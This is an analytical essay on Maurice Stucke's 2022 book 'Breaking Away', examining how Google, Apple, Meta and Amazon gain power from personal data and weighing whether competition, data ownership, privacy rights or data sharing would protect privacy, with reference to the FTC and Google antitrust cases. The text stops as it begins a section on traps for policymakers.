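# Maurice Stucke's "Breaking Away" (2022): Data Power, Privacy and Autonomy

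## The book and the companies it describes

*Breaking Away: How to Regain Control Over Our Data, Privacy, and Autonomy* is a 2022 book by Maurice Stucke, a law professor at the University of Tennessee, about the power that Google, Apple, Facebook (now Meta) and Amazon draw from personal data. Stucke was an antitrust prosecutor at the US Department of Justice before becoming an academic. He later advised the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US agency for competition and consumer protection, during the Biden administration, according to his Columbia Business School profile. The Institute for New Economic Thinking, a research organization, places him in the "New Brandeis School", a group of scholars who reject the antitrust orthodoxy of the 1980s and after.

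When Stucke wrote *Breaking Away* (2022), many people had already described the power of these four companies, but fewer had asked whether the proposed remedies would work. He takes up three questions that, according to his publisher's summary, policymakers had not fully addressed. He asks whether more competition would necessarily improve privacy, who owns personal data and whether ownership is even the right question, and what follows for policy if data is non-rivalrous, meaning that one party can use it without leaving less for others.

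The first two of the eleven chapters describe how the four firms rose and the tactics they share. Chapter 3 covers the gaps in the law and the proposals to fill them. Chapters 4 to 7 each examine one possible answer: competition, data ownership, privacy as a fundamental right, and the wider use of non-rivalrous data. Chapter 8 covers cases where competition and privacy conflict, chapter 9 sets out Stucke's own framework, and chapter 10 responds to critics of a ban on "surveillance capitalism". The last chapter is called "Signs of hope".

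In a review also titled *Breaking Away*, Kirk (2023) reads Stucke as treating the companies as rational actors in a market that rewards exploiting users. Stucke's argument does not rest on the companies having bad character. The account of their power therefore covers both how they came to dominate and what their business model pays them to do with that position.

### How a data-opoly gains and keeps power

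"Data-opoly" is Stucke's word for a powerful firm that controls a large amount of personal data. His law review article *Addressing Personal Data Collection as Unfair Methods of Competition* (2023) cites the book throughout and adds Microsoft to the book's four companies. In it, Stucke traces the data to "ecosystems" of linked services, which attract users, sellers, advertisers, publishers and app developers. He also names several features of digital markets that let one firm get ahead of its rivals and stay ahead.

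Serving an extra user costs a search engine or a social network almost nothing, so the average cost per user falls as the firm grows, and a small entrant starts at a disadvantage. Network effects add to this disadvantage, because a service becomes more valuable to each user as more people use it. People join the social network their friends are on, for example. The effect is indirect for operating systems. Developers write apps for the system with the most users, and the apps then attract more users.

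In a 2018 memorandum, Thomas Cunningham, a data scientist and economist at Facebook, studied how sharp this effect can be. Investigators for the US House Judiciary Committee obtained the memorandum in 2020. Cunningham found that WhatsApp and other regional messaging apps tended to reach either more than 90 percent of a country or less than 10 percent. He wrote of social apps in general that "either everyone uses them, or no-one uses them". A rival with a somewhat better product cannot succeed in such a market unless a great many people switch to it at once.

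Data gives the leader a further advantage, most visibly in search. Any competent search engine can answer a common query, such as one asking for the capital of Hungary, but rare queries are harder. Stucke cites the UK competition authority's estimate that rare queries make up about 25 to 30 percent of a search engine's daily queries. An engine's answers to them improve as the company records which links people click. Google receives more rare queries than its competitors, so its results improve faster, and better results attract more users, who enter more rare queries. The UK authority concluded that a lack of comparable click data was likely a key limit on smaller engines' ability to compete.

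Users who dislike Facebook's privacy practices also find it hard to leave, because they have to move their photographs and messages elsewhere and persuade friends to come too. Stucke points to the aftermath of the 2018 scandal over Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that obtained Facebook users' data without their consent. The share of users who believed that Facebook was committed to privacy fell to 28 percent, from 79 percent the year before, yet the company gained more than 400 million monthly users over the next two years. This fits his account, but growth in places where Facebook was still spreading could have produced the same total even if many unhappy users had left.

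Stucke includes Apple on the list, although it earns most of its money from devices, because of its contract with Google. Google pays Apple a share of advertising revenue, reportedly $12 billion in 2019, to be the default search engine on Apple products. Apple therefore earns more when its customers search more on Google and Google learns more about them. The default also keeps users, and their data, away from smaller search engines that promise more privacy.

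### Acquire, copy or kill

A good new idea can still threaten a dominant firm. Stucke argues that the four companies respond to that threat with the same set of tactics, which he calls "ACK", for acquire, copy or kill. He explains how he thinks it works in *Giant Tech Firms Plan to Read Your Mind and Control Your Emotions*, Parramore's interview with him about the book.

Detection comes before any of the three. Because data on what people use and buy flows through its services, a data-opoly can tell which small firm will one day threaten it, which a steel or car monopoly of the last century could not easily do. Stucke calls this ability a "nowcasting radar". His main example is Onavo, a Facebook-owned app that he describes, with some irony, as a privacy app. Onavo was a virtual private network, which routes a phone's internet traffic through an intermediary, and it let Facebook see how people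 used other companies' apps. Stucke told Parramore that Facebook could see from the data that WhatsApp was becoming a threat because it was turning from a messaging service into something closer to a social network. Facebook bought WhatsApp in 2014.

Documents support most of this story. The House Judiciary Committee staff found that Facebook used Onavo data to track use of other firms' apps and circulated the results to senior executives, including its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. How much the data mattered to the WhatsApp purchase is less certain. InsuranceNewsNet's *House Judiciary Subcommittee on Antitrust Issues Report on Investigation of Competition* (2021), a reprint of part of the same staff report, includes Zuckerberg's testimony that Onavo was "one of the signals that we had about WhatsApp's trajectory" but that "we didn't need it".

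Stucke counts five ways that acquiring a young rival protects the buyer. The purchase removes a threat, keeps the startup out of the hands of another large firm, denies competitors its technology, and deprives them of the users they would need to reach scale. It also creates a "kill zone", an area of business that investors avoid because they expect the dominant firm to buy or crush any startup there. He cites a working paper by Raghuram Rajan, Sai Krishna Kamepalli and Luigi Zingales, who found that after Facebook or Google bought a company, investment in similar startups fell by more than 40 percent over three years and the number of deals by more than 20 percent.

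The threat of copying a company's product can help persuade its owners to sell. In 2012, while Facebook was building its own photo app, Zuckerberg wrote to Kevin Systrom, the head of Instagram, that how they engaged now would determine "how much we're partners vs. competitors down the line". Systrom asked one of his investors whether Zuckerberg would go into "destroy mode" if he refused to sell, and he ended up selling. Evan Spiegel of Snapchat turned down $3 billion in 2013, and Instagram later introduced Stories, a near replica of Snapchat's Stories. In less than a year, Instagram's version had 200 million daily users, compared with 161 million for Snapchat's. Stucke says that old monopolies also copied products, but that a data-opoly can do it in a way that stops the rival from ever reaching the size it needs.

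Facebook let outside apps connect to its map of who knows whom, and it could try to kill a rival app by withdrawing that access. It cut off the short-video app Vine in 2013, and Vine's owner, Twitter, closed the app in 2016. Facebook told the House investigators that it restricts apps for breaking its policies, not merely for competing with it. The House staff judged this inconsistent with the company's internal messages, including one in which Zuckerberg favored stricter enforcement and "identifying companies as competitors".

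The conduct is well documented, at least for Facebook, but whether it produced a lasting monopoly is a separate question, on which the FTC lost. According to the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell's summary, Judge James Boasberg ruled on November 18, 2025, that the agency had failed to prove that Meta currently holds a monopoly in personal social networking, whatever its position when it bought Instagram and WhatsApp. He found ample evidence that Meta now competes with TikTok and YouTube, though the House staff had put YouTube outside Facebook's market five years earlier. The ruling does not refute Stucke's concept, since a firm can hold vast amounts of personal data without being a monopolist in law, but his view that rivals can hardly weaken such a firm's position looks less convincing for Meta than it did in 2022.

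### How advertising turns data into money

Most of these services are free to users. The companies earn money by selling advertisers access to users' attention, and the price depends partly on how much the companies know about those users.

In contextual advertising, the seller chooses an ad to suit the page or program it appears beside, such as one for running shoes next to an article on marathons, and needs no knowledge of the individual reader or viewer. Behavioral advertising targets people using profiles, which the company assembles from what they do on its own services and, through trackers, on services run by others. Facebook receives data when a user opens a website that carries its "Like" button, whether or not the user clicks it. Stucke, drawing on the book, reports that health apps alone sent Facebook about a billion records of user activity a day, and that the company attached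 some 200 traits to the profiles of its 2.8 billion users. Advertisers then pay to reach people with particular traits, wherever those people are online.

People's responses to ads also become data. Atlas, an advertising system that Facebook bought from Microsoft in 2013, recorded which browser had displayed a shop's ad and recognized that browser when its user later bought the item. A company that can show an advertiser which ads led to sales can charge more, and it also learns whom to target next. Kirk describes this as a feedback loop that erodes privacy.

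According to company filings that Stucke cites, advertising supplied $110.9 billion of Google's $137.7 billion in revenue in the first half of 2022, and nearly all of Meta's $56.7 billion. These totals include every kind of advertising, even search ads that mostly match the words a person has just typed, so they are only an upper limit on what behavioral advertising earns. Comparing social media companies comes closer to measuring those earnings. In July 2020, Facebook reported revenue of $36.49 per user in the United States and Canada, while Snap, Snapchat's owner, reported $3.48 in North America. Facebook's users spent a little over twice as long on the app, according to its own 2018 figures, which would not explain a tenfold gap in revenue. House staff attributed the gap to Facebook's data and its reach, but we can't tell from these figures how much each contributed.

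For Stucke, the important difference is that a seller of behavioral advertising always gains from a deeper profile of the reader, while a seller of contextual advertising gains nothing from one. He concedes that contextual advertising would still reward companies for keeping people looking at a screen, and that apps might still work like slot machines. But without personal data, nobody could build "the perfect slot machine to addict you in particular".

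### From predicting wants to manipulating behavior

The "autonomy" in the book's subtitle refers to people's ability to make their own choices. Stucke argues that the behavioral advertising industry has moved from predicting what people want to manipulating what they do. He accepts that data can help sellers meet people's wants, which is how advertisers usually defend behavioral targeting. A teenager leaving for college who sees ads for suitable laptops spends less time searching and is better off. But the same teenager may also see a stream of images that make her feel inferior, because insecurity keeps her looking and makes her easier to sell to. Stucke also gives the example of gambling apps that identify people prone to addiction, estimate how much each will lose, and draw them back when they are already in financial trouble.

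Parramore objected that an advertisement for a chocolate bar is also meant to change behavior. Stucke replied that companies used to meet existing demand and now create it. This does not fully answer the objection, since advertisers were creating demand long before the internet. His slot-machine remark offers a better distinction. A profile lets a company find one person's weakness and choose when to exploit it, while a billboard works the same way on everyone who passes.

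Stucke cites press reports from 2017 that Facebook told advertisers it could identify teenagers who felt "insecure" or "worthless", as well as the company's patents on detecting emotion. The press reports are good evidence that Facebook offered the capability, but the patents show only that it worked on the idea and wanted to own it. When Stucke writes that the "ultimate aim" is to find and appeal to people's fears and anger, he is inferring a purpose from these materials. The charge of manipulation depends on how far such targeting changes what people buy or how they vote, which neither the reports nor the patents measure.

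Stucke predicts that technology will be able to read people's thoughts, based on an experiment at the University of California, San Francisco. He described the experiment to Parramore and discusses it in another book, written with Ariel Ezrachi. A man with speech paralysis tried to say sentences, and an algorithm decoded the words from his brain signals at about 18 words a minute with 93 percent accuracy. Facebook helped to fund the research. Stucke also predicts that headsets for virtual worlds could use the technology to personalize what their wearers see. But the patient was trying to speak and wanted to be understood, and reading a shopper's unspoken thoughts is a much harder problem. Facebook's funding is evidence that it was interested, but not that it had a product. The case against behavioral advertising does not depend on this prediction.

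### The law in 2022

When the book came out, the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), in force since 2018, covered personal data in every industry. The United States had no equivalent. Congress was considering a general federal privacy bill, the American Data Privacy and Protection Act, in 2022, but by late 2023 it had passed neither that bill nor a substitute.

California had gone furthest among the states. The California Consumer Privacy Act of 2018 gave residents the right to opt out of the sale of their data, and many companies responded by making the process so laborious that some people never finished it. Under the California Privacy Rights Act of 2020, consent does not count if it was obtained through dark patterns, which are interface designs that steer people into choices they would not otherwise make. The act also lets people refuse advertising based on tracking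 across different companies' sites.

Stucke told Parramore that the 2020 act was a clear advance but left a large loophole. Companies may still use first-party data, which they collect directly from people using their services, for behavioral advertising unless the data counts as sensitive. Without outside trackers, a newspaper knows little about its readers beyond what they do on its own site, while Google and Facebook see far more of a person's day through the services they own. A rule against tracking across sites therefore hurts the newspaper more than it hurts Google and Facebook, and could strengthen the firms Stucke worries about most.

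For most other Americans, the main protection was the Federal Trade Commission Act of 1914, which bans unfair or deceptive practices. Stucke explains that both parts of the ban have limits. A company does not deceive anyone if it openly discloses how much data it takes. To call a practice unfair, the FTC must show a substantial injury that consumers could not reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits. Courts may also want to see economic harm, which a loss of privacy often does not involve. Children had stronger protection. Since the FTC changed its rules in 2012, websites covered by the federal children's privacy law have needed parental consent before using persistent identifiers for behavioral advertising.

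The FTC's largest privacy case shows the limits of the statute it relied on. In 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion over deceptive statements about privacy. Two of the five commissioners dissented. One of them, Rohit Chopra, argued that the violations came directly from the behavioral advertising model and that the settlement did little to change it. The majority answered that the agency lacked the power to impose stronger limits on data, writing that the century-old act "does not give us free rein to impose these restrictions".

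## How to tell whether more competition would protect privacy

Many reformers hope competition will improve privacy. They treat privacy as one part of a product's quality, like the battery life of a phone. They reason that if people value privacy, a company that offers more of it will win customers, and its rivals will have to follow. A related view treats personal data as the price of a free service, so a company that collects more data is raising its price. According to MediaPost's *Meta Users Press Appeals Court To Reinstate Monopoly Claims* (2026), Facebook users have made this second argument in court, alleging that a monopoly let the company take their data without paying for it.

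Regulators have taken up the idea too. *Untangling Privacy and Competition* (Bamberger and Corren, 2026) recounts that when the European Commission reviewed Facebook's purchase of WhatsApp in 2014, it counted privacy and security among the features on which messaging apps compete. The FTC went further in its 2021 complaint against Facebook, arguing that the company's ability to weaken privacy without losing many users was itself a sign of market power.

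Stucke accepts part of this. He told Parramore that Facebook could not risk being so "rapacious" with data while MySpace was still a serious rival. He doubts that new rivals would restore that restraint, because an industry has since grown up around extracting data to influence behavior. The concession is a little awkward for him, because MySpace also sold advertising and still seems to have held Facebook back. He could reply that advertising in those years depended much less on detailed profiles. That is plausible, but he gave Parramore no measurements of what Facebook collected then and now.

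### The test for a race to the bottom

Stucke's test comes from *Competition Overdose*, an earlier book he wrote with Ariel Ezrachi. The test is to consider what happens when all competitors copy a practice that first gave one of them an edge. For example, a hockey player who stops wearing a helmet gains a slight advantage. Once the others do the same, the advantage disappears and everyone has a greater risk of head injury. Any player who puts a helmet back on alone is at a disadvantage, but a league rule requiring helmets can solve the problem, and the players themselves may want one.

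Stucke gives the example of Robert Steiner, a former president of the toy company Kenner Products, who at first wanted the toy industry to police its own television commercials. Steiner came to fear that honest commercials would not sell toys when competitors exaggerated, and that once everyone exaggerated, television advertising would stop working for all of them. Laws against deception stop this race to exaggerate and leave companies to compete in ways that benefit their customers.

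Under Stucke's test, competition is a race to the bottom if it leaves the competitors and society worse off. Considering only the competitors would give the wrong answer when shops keep undercutting each other, because their margins shrink but customers gain. Stucke's verdict on behavioral advertising therefore depends on how much profiling harms users. Someone who thinks that people lose little from profiling, and gain from more relevant ads, could accept the test and still see ordinary competition.

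Suppose a court split Meta into Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. Stucke expects the new companies to depend on behavioral advertising as Meta does, and to compete to hold people's attention and influence what they do. He told Parramore that adding more firms only makes for "a quicker race to the bottom". If Instagram gave up profiling, its advertisers could move to Facebook. If all the companies kept profiling, none would gain an advantage, and users would have several companies studying them.

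He leaves out one possible benefit of a break-up, which is that it would also divide the data. Each company would hold a less detailed profile of each user than Meta can assemble from all three services, at least until the companies began to trade data with each other. Bamberger and Corren count limits on combining data among the few competition remedies that also help privacy.

### Two publishers

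The incentive is easier to see with smaller companies, such as two news sites, A and B, that depend on advertising. When both use profiles to personalize their ads, each earns 100. If A switches to contextual advertising and B does not, A's revenue falls to about 30. That figure is based on an estimate by the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) that publishers earned about 70 percent less when they could not personalize ads but their competitors could. The two figures for a rival that has also switched are invented for illustration.

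| A's choice | A's revenue if B personalizes | A's revenue if B uses contextual ads |
|---|---|---|
| Personalize | 100 (starting point) | 120 (illustrative) |
| Use contextual ads | 30 (from the CMA's estimate) | 80 (illustrative) |

With these numbers, A and B each earn more by personalizing, whatever the other does. The claim that neither site will stop first depends only on the left-hand column. As long as a site earns 100 by continuing and 30 by stopping alone, it will continue.

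Suppose a third site, C, also personalizes and takes a third of the advertising, so that each site earns 67, and that a site which stops alone still loses 70 percent. A now earns 67 if it continues and 20 if it stops. Both amounts are smaller than before, but A still earns more by continuing. The example supports Stucke's claim that more competitors would not end the practice, but not his further claim that they would speed it up. For that, each new rival would have to increase the reward for collecting more data.

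Stucke says an ethical publisher faces a Hobson's choice. The publisher can give up most of its advertising revenue, charge for subscriptions while its rivals charge nothing, or keep tracking readers until enough of them are willing to pay. Similarly, YouTube's channel owners can turn off behavioral advertising, but Google warns them that this may significantly reduce their revenue. Rebecca Slaughter, then an FTC commissioner, wrote in 2019 that hardly any would turn it off.

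### Where the 70 percent comes from

Thornton, Jenkins and colleagues (2020), in *Opening the Black Box*, explain how they and other CMA staff produced the estimate. In the summer of 2019, Google ran a worldwide randomized trial involving third-party cookies, the small files that let advertising companies recognize a browser as it moves between websites. The CMA obtained the British part of the data, which covered a few million impressions (individual displays of an ad). Google had randomly assigned each impression either to a group where its systems worked as usual or to one where they could not use the information linked to the cookie.

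After correcting for several problems with the sample, the CMA's best estimate was that blocking this information cut average publisher revenue by around 70 percent. The loss was larger for users with older cookies, who probably had fuller profiles, and smaller for users of browsers that limit tracking, such as Safari and Firefox. Because Google assigned the impressions at random, the results are good evidence that the missing data caused the loss.

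But as Thornton and colleagues point out, the trial cannot show what would happen if every publisher stopped at once. Google blocked the data for only a small share of impressions, so advertisers that knew nothing about one reader could bid for another. If profiles disappeared everywhere, advertisers would still want to reach people and would probably spend more on contextual ads. Some might find other ways to track people.

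Publishers' support for a rule against profiling would therefore depend heavily on the table's illustrative figure of 80. If that figure is right, each publisher would lose 20 from a rule that stopped them all from profiling users, and they would have reason to oppose it. If the true figure were 110, the publishers would be like the hockey players, and would gain from a rule that none of them could follow alone. Users would escape the profiling in both cases, but a lawmaker would face more opposition from publishers in the first.

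Later tests came somewhat closer to the missing number. In the first half of 2024, Google and other advertising companies tested the Privacy Sandbox, Google's tools for replacing third-party cookies in its Chrome browser. Publishers earned around 30 percent less per impression without the cookies, even with the new tools, according to the CMA's *Testing of Google’s Privacy Sandbox proposals* (2025). In one version of the tests, no bidder could use cookies on the affected browsers, but those browsers made up only about 1 percent of traffic, so advertisers could still spend their money on the rest. The tools also replaced some of the cookies' functions, so the 30 percent does not measure a switch to purely contextual ads. Google announced in April 2025 that it would keep the cookies, and it never tested removing them for all Chrome users.

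By these estimates, a site that respected its readers' privacy would need more views to earn the same revenue. If it earned 30 percent of the usual revenue per view, it would need more than three times as many views. At 70 percent, it would need about 43 percent more. Competition over privacy could in principle bring in those extra views, but only if readers notice the difference between sites and care enough to switch.

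### Privacy ratings and market power

If market power worsens privacy, services with more market power should tend to have worse privacy. Cooper and Yun (2022), in *Antitrust & Privacy*, looked for this pattern in two sets of data. They compared the grades that PrivacyGrade.org gave to apps with several indirect measures of market power. They also matched website traffic figures from the analytics company SimilarWeb to privacy ratings from the search engine DuckDuckGo, and tested across 37 categories of websites whether ratings were worse where a few sites had most of the traffic. Neither comparison showed a systematic relationship.

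The result counts against the view that privacy improves as soon as a market has more competitors. It also doesn't support the strongest version of Stucke's argument, that extra firms speed up the race to the bottom, because the crowded categories did not have the worst ratings. His more modest claim, that competition alone won't protect privacy, fits the data well. Websites in different categories can sell ads in the same way, so they might track their visitors to a similar degree however many competitors they have.

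Correlations of this kind can't settle whether more competition would protect privacy, though. They compare different markets rather than following one market as a rival enters or leaves. A dominant company may also be freer to collect data but better able to keep it secure, and these two effects could cancel out. And a website category is only a rough stand-in for a market, because a news site competes for attention with social networks and games, so a null result here is weaker evidence than one from more precise measures.

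Cooper and Yun conclude that antitrust is a poor tool for protecting privacy. Stucke would partly agree, but he disagrees with them about why markets might supply too little privacy. Cooper and Yun think the likely reason is that people know too little about what companies do with their data. They favor consumer protection that informs people and helps companies make promises people can believe, which could encourage competition over privacy. They also think courts should dismiss antitrust complaints that merely assert a link between market power and weaker privacy.

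Stucke agrees that people cannot judge what they are giving away, but he thinks better information helps little when they must accept a company's terms or go without the service. In the publisher example, informing readers changes A's decision only if enough of them then leave B for A. The disagreement is largely about whether informed people would, or could, switch. Facebook's growth after the Cambridge Analytica scandal suggests that bad publicity is not enough to make people leave a social network. This is weaker evidence about news sites, which readers can leave easily.

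### Regulating the market for personal data directly

The law professors Bamberger and Corren are more pessimistic than Stucke about competition law. They argue that it often works against privacy because its usual remedies spread data around. If a dominant company's data keeps rivals out, the obvious remedy is to make the company share it, which helps the rivals but leaves more companies holding the data.

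Bamberger and Corren also describe cases where a dominant company restricts tracking and competition authorities object. In 2021, Apple began requiring apps to ask permission before tracking iPhone users across other companies' services. Meta estimated that the change would cost it about $10 billion in 2022. France's competition authority fined Apple €150 million in March 2025 for the way it had introduced the prompt. They present this as a direct conflict between privacy and competition, but the French objection was narrower. Apple's prompt did not meet the legal standard for consent, so app publishers had to show a second one, and users had to agree twice but refuse only once. The authority also noted that Apple kept its own access to large amounts of data. A simpler prompt might have protected privacy without breaking competition law.

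Stucke's better point is that regulators confuse two markets. Users might want companies to compete on privacy, while advertisers want them to compete on targeting. When the European Commission reviewed Facebook's purchase of WhatsApp, it began by treating privacy as something users valued. But it then found that targeted ads on WhatsApp would cause no problem, because enough other companies sold targeted advertising. This reasoning protected advertisers from high prices but did nothing for WhatsApp users' privacy.

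The same confusion can arise in search. Thornton and colleagues found that the top text ad cost 30 to 40 percent more per click on Google than on Bing for comparable searches. More competition might bring that price down, and shoppers might benefit if advertisers passed on the savings. But neither search engine would have a reason to collect less data.

Bamberger and Corren conclude that governments should regulate the market for personal data directly, by limiting what companies may collect, combine and use. Stucke takes a similar position, starting with limits on behavioral advertising. Bamberger and Corren base their conclusion on what regulators and courts have done, and an authority that took privacy more seriously could decide some of these cases differently. But it still could not order a company to collect less just because users would be better off. It would first have to find harm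 to competition, and there may be none in a market where many companies all track their users.

### TikTok and the case against Meta

Stucke told Parramore that "adding TikTok to the mix didn't improve our privacy." TikTok is a useful test because it is the kind of large new rival that advocates of competition had hoped for. The ruling in the FTC's case against Meta provides evidence of how much competition TikTok brought.

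The FTC asked Judge Boasberg to treat apps for keeping up with friends and family as a separate market from video apps such as TikTok and YouTube. In its opinion in *Federal Trade Commission v. Meta Platforms, Inc.*, the court said that this division might once have made sense but no longer did. According to the passages quoted in Steptoe's *musings on meta*, Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and YouTube now have "nearly identical" features, and users treat them as alternatives. Skadden's *FTC Loses Retroactive Merger Challenge* (2025) explains that Meta's position in earlier years did not count because the FTC had to show a current or imminent violation.

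Suppose the judge was right and Meta faces strong competition. If companies compete on privacy as they do on other kinds of quality, Meta should have offered more privacy to keep its users. But the court found competition over video. Sullivan & Cromwell note that Meta's apps had moved away from friends' posts toward videos suggested by an algorithm. Meta told the appeals court that friends' posts now make up less than 15 percent of Facebook's feed and 5 percent of Instagram's, as MediaPost's *Meta Fights FTC Bid To Revive Monopoly Charges* (2026) reports. A feed of suggested videos works better the more the company knows about what each person watches, so competing with TikTok probably gave Meta more reason to study its users.

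That is an inference from the product, and nobody in the case measured privacy before and after TikTok arrived. Without TikTok, Meta might have collected just as much data, or more. Stucke's remark is a reasonable reading of events, but the ruling does not prove it.

The ruling also shows how hard it is to get a court to count privacy as part of quality. The FTC argued that Meta's apps had become worse, partly because they carried more ads. The judge found that the apps had continuously improved and that the number of ads was only one aspect of quality, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal District Court Rejects the FTC's Monopolization Case Against Meta Platforms*. By that reasoning, a court could find that an app had improved because its videos got better, even if the company took more data. The case is not over. In October 2026, the FTC was asking the appeals court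 to reinstate it, according to MediaPost's *FTC Presses To Revive Antitrust Case Against Meta* (2026).

### Rivals that do not need profiles

Competition has the best chance of improving privacy when the new rival makes its money in a different way. DuckDuckGo competes with Google by promising not to track people, and it told the CMA that it relies on contextual advertising (*Summary of responses to our consultation*). Contextual advertising works for search because a person who types "cheap flights to Rome" has already told the search engine what to advertise. Thornton and colleagues note that personalization matters more for display and video ads. A search engine that gives up profiles should therefore lose much less than the news site in the example, and it does not face A's choice between 100 and 30.

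Such a rival still faces Google's advantage in rare queries, which Thornton and colleagues measured by comparing a week of British searches on Google and Bing. Google's data included 31.5 percent of the queries that Bing received only once or twice, while Bing's data included just 1 percent of the queries that Google received only once or twice. Stucke told Parramore that he would still use Google because DuckDuckGo's results are not as good. A competition remedy that gave smaller search engines access to data about searches and clicks might help them catch up, but it would have to remove anything that identified the people searching to avoid the damage that Bamberger and Corren describe.

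Facebook's purchase of WhatsApp shows how a merger can remove a competitor that offers more privacy. Before the purchase, WhatsApp's founders had publicly refused to sell ads because companies that sell them put their engineers to work collecting personal data. The FTC said in its complaint that strong privacy had helped WhatsApp succeed and that the purchase eliminated an alternative for people who wanted that privacy. An independent WhatsApp might have started selling ads later. But by blocking the purchase, regulators could have preserved a large competitor that did not yet need to profile its users, without designing a new privacy rule.

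Stucke's argument is strongest against a break-up that leaves every new company selling behavioral ads. It is a weaker argument against stopping a data-opoly from buying or shutting out a rival with a different business model. The number of competitors matters less than whether any of them can stay in business without profiling people. If none can, as with news sites that depend on display ads, policymakers can only change the rules for all of them.

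## Choosing rules for personal data

### Making people the owners of their data

Some reformers want to make people the legal owners of their data. A company that wanted someone's location history would then have to ask for it and perhaps pay. People would get a share of the money made from their data, and anyone who valued privacy more than the payment could refuse to sell.

Stucke told Parramore that personal data lacks what an ordinary market needs. A shopper can judge the price of a box of screws by multiplying the price of one screw. Someone who gives an app their location does not know who will use it or for what. Facts that reveal little separately can also reveal a lot together. Stucke compares pricing them one by one to valuing a Georges Seurat painting dot by dot, when only the company can see the whole picture.

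People who own their data cannot fence it off like land, because other people's choices can expose it. The police may be able to trace someone who has never taken a DNA test through a relative who has. A friend may post a photograph of someone's child on Facebook. Ownership also gives people little power over a company they cannot easily leave. After the Cambridge Analytica scandal, Zuckerberg kept telling Congress that users own their data. Facebook could grant users ownership and still require them to hand over the data to use the service.

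People would have more bargaining power with, say, a weather app, because they could choose another. But they still could not price their data or stop friends from exposing it, so breaking up the data-opolies would not make data ownership work. In ProMarket, Stucke suggests asking "How can we better control our data, privacy, and autonomy" instead of who owns the data.

### Privacy as a fundamental right

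A fundamental right to privacy can prevent people from selling some uses of their data, whereas a property right would let them. California's constitution calls privacy "inalienable", and Colorado's privacy law calls it fundamental. In *AI, Antitrust & Privacy* (2025), Stucke notes that California's privacy law ties this right to people's ability to control the use and sale of their information, which is close to his own aim.

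Stucke doubts that declaring a right changes what companies earn from data. He gives the example of a US Supreme Court ruling that the government needs a warrant to obtain people's location data. Companies could still sell such data, so the first Trump administration bought it from commercial databases instead and used it to find people who were in the country illegally.

Europe provides a larger test, because the European Union treats data protection as a fundamental right and the GDPR requires data minimization. In the first quarter of 2018, just before the regulation took effect, Meta earned about $3 billion from advertising to users in Europe. In the same quarter of 2025 it earned $9.5 billion, an increase of 218 percent, compared with 228 percent in the United States and Canada. Meta might have grown faster in Europe without the GDPR, but growth in the two regions was similar enough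 that there is little sign of a large effect.

Stucke blames gaps in the regulation and weak enforcement by Ireland's privacy regulator, which oversees Google and Meta. He acknowledges that Europe may be changing, since the EU's highest court limited Meta's data collection for advertising in 2023 and 2024. His evidence therefore counts against relying on a broad right without specific rules and a willing enforcer. The right may still be useful, because courts may find it easier to uphold specific rules when a recognized right supports them.

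### Opting out of tracking

California's approach allows behavioral advertising but lets people refuse part of it. People can keep personalized ads if they like them, or object without giving up the service. By mid-2025, twenty states, with about half the US population, had laws of this kind.

Stucke expects few people to use the right to opt out, because most people keep the settings they start with. He calculates that someone who visits 130 websites a day and spends a minute opting out of each would need more than two hours. That exaggerates the burden, since people return to many of the same sites and some states let a browser send the refusal automatically. Many people who would never look for an opt-out will also evidently refuse tracking when asked. About 75 percent of iPhone users had done so by April 2022, after Apple required apps to ask.

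The bigger problem is the loophole for first-party data, which is not limited to California. Iowa's law, for example, does not cover ads based on what people do on a company's own or affiliated sites. Seven of Google's products had more than 2 billion users each by 2024, so the exemption leaves Google with a great deal of data. The laws also give companies a reason to add more services, because the data they collect on those services is exempt.

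Eighteen of the states also promise a right to opt out of profiling. Seventeen of them limit this right to profiling used for decisions with legal or similarly serious effects, such as decisions about loans, housing or jobs. Under that limit, a gambling app can keep using profiles to persuade its customers to bet more. California was still writing its rules in mid-2025.

Ormerod argues in *Disciplining Mechanisms* that privacy rules tend to benefit the largest firms. *The Antitrust and Privacy Interface* (Pinto, Sokol and Zhu, 2024) reviews empirical studies and finds that the relationship between privacy laws and competition is more complex than that. The effect on competition probably depends largely on how lawmakers write the rule. A rule that covered first-party data would remove the advantage that Stucke describes.

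### Sharing data with rivals and researchers

Data is non-rivalrous, so a company can share it and still have it. Stucke told Parramore that universities could learn a lot about psychology and health from Facebook's data, and that data from wearable devices could help doctors predict disease. Currently, the companies choose which researchers get access. Small firms also lack the large datasets they need to develop AI.

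But a use can be valuable to someone without being good for the person the data describes. In *Data Competition Won't Protect Your Privacy*, an article for the Institute for New Economic Thinking, Stucke lists several users of one phone's location. Apple could find the phone if its owner lost it, a navigation app could measure traffic, and a health department could trace contacts during an epidemic. An advertiser could profile the owner, and a stalker could follow her. None of them would use up the data, so a lawmaker cannot decide which of them should have it from the fact that it is non-rivalrous.

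Kirk describes a dilemma that Stucke calls the "competition–privacy lever". Sharing data more widely weakens people's control over it, while limiting its collection more strictly can make a service worse. Google Maps, for example, relies on users' locations to stay accurate.

### Google's search data

The US government's search case against Google has made this dilemma a practical problem. Judge Amit Mehta ruled in 2024 that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search. In September 2025 he ordered it to give qualified competitors certain data from its search index and certain data about how people use its results, but not advertising data. To qualify, a competitor must meet data-security standards and accept audits. Google must apply privacy safeguards to the user data before sharing it.

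Smaller search engines most need data on rare queries, where Google's lead is greatest. Rare queries are also the most likely to identify someone, because people search for their own name, their street or an unusual illness. In 2006 the internet company AOL published the searches of about 650,000 users with numbers in place of names, and *New York Times* reporters identified one woman from her searches. Releasing only queries typed by many different people would protect users like her, but it would withhold much of the data competitors need. Audits can reduce the risk of misuse, but competitors would still need the queries most likely to identify people.

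The order may not survive appeal. Google has asked the appeals court to overturn the monopoly ruling (MediaPost's *Google Pushes Court To Scuttle Search Monopoly Verdict*, 2026), and if it wins, its duty to share data would almost certainly end. The government wants the same court to go further than the order and stop Google from sharing search revenue with Apple and others (MediaPost's *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court*, 2026). Both sides requested oral argument as early as December 9, 2026 (Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*). They are still fighting over how to carry out the order, and Google objects that the government's demands go beyond it (Law360's *Google Says DOJ Overreaching With Proposed Antitrust Fixes*).

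### Traps for policymakers

In *Breaking Away*, Stucke warns of four traps for policymakers when privacy and competition conflict, and his articles describe two of them. In the first, a court counts the savings from cheaper behavioral advertising but discounts privacy harms because they are harder to measure.

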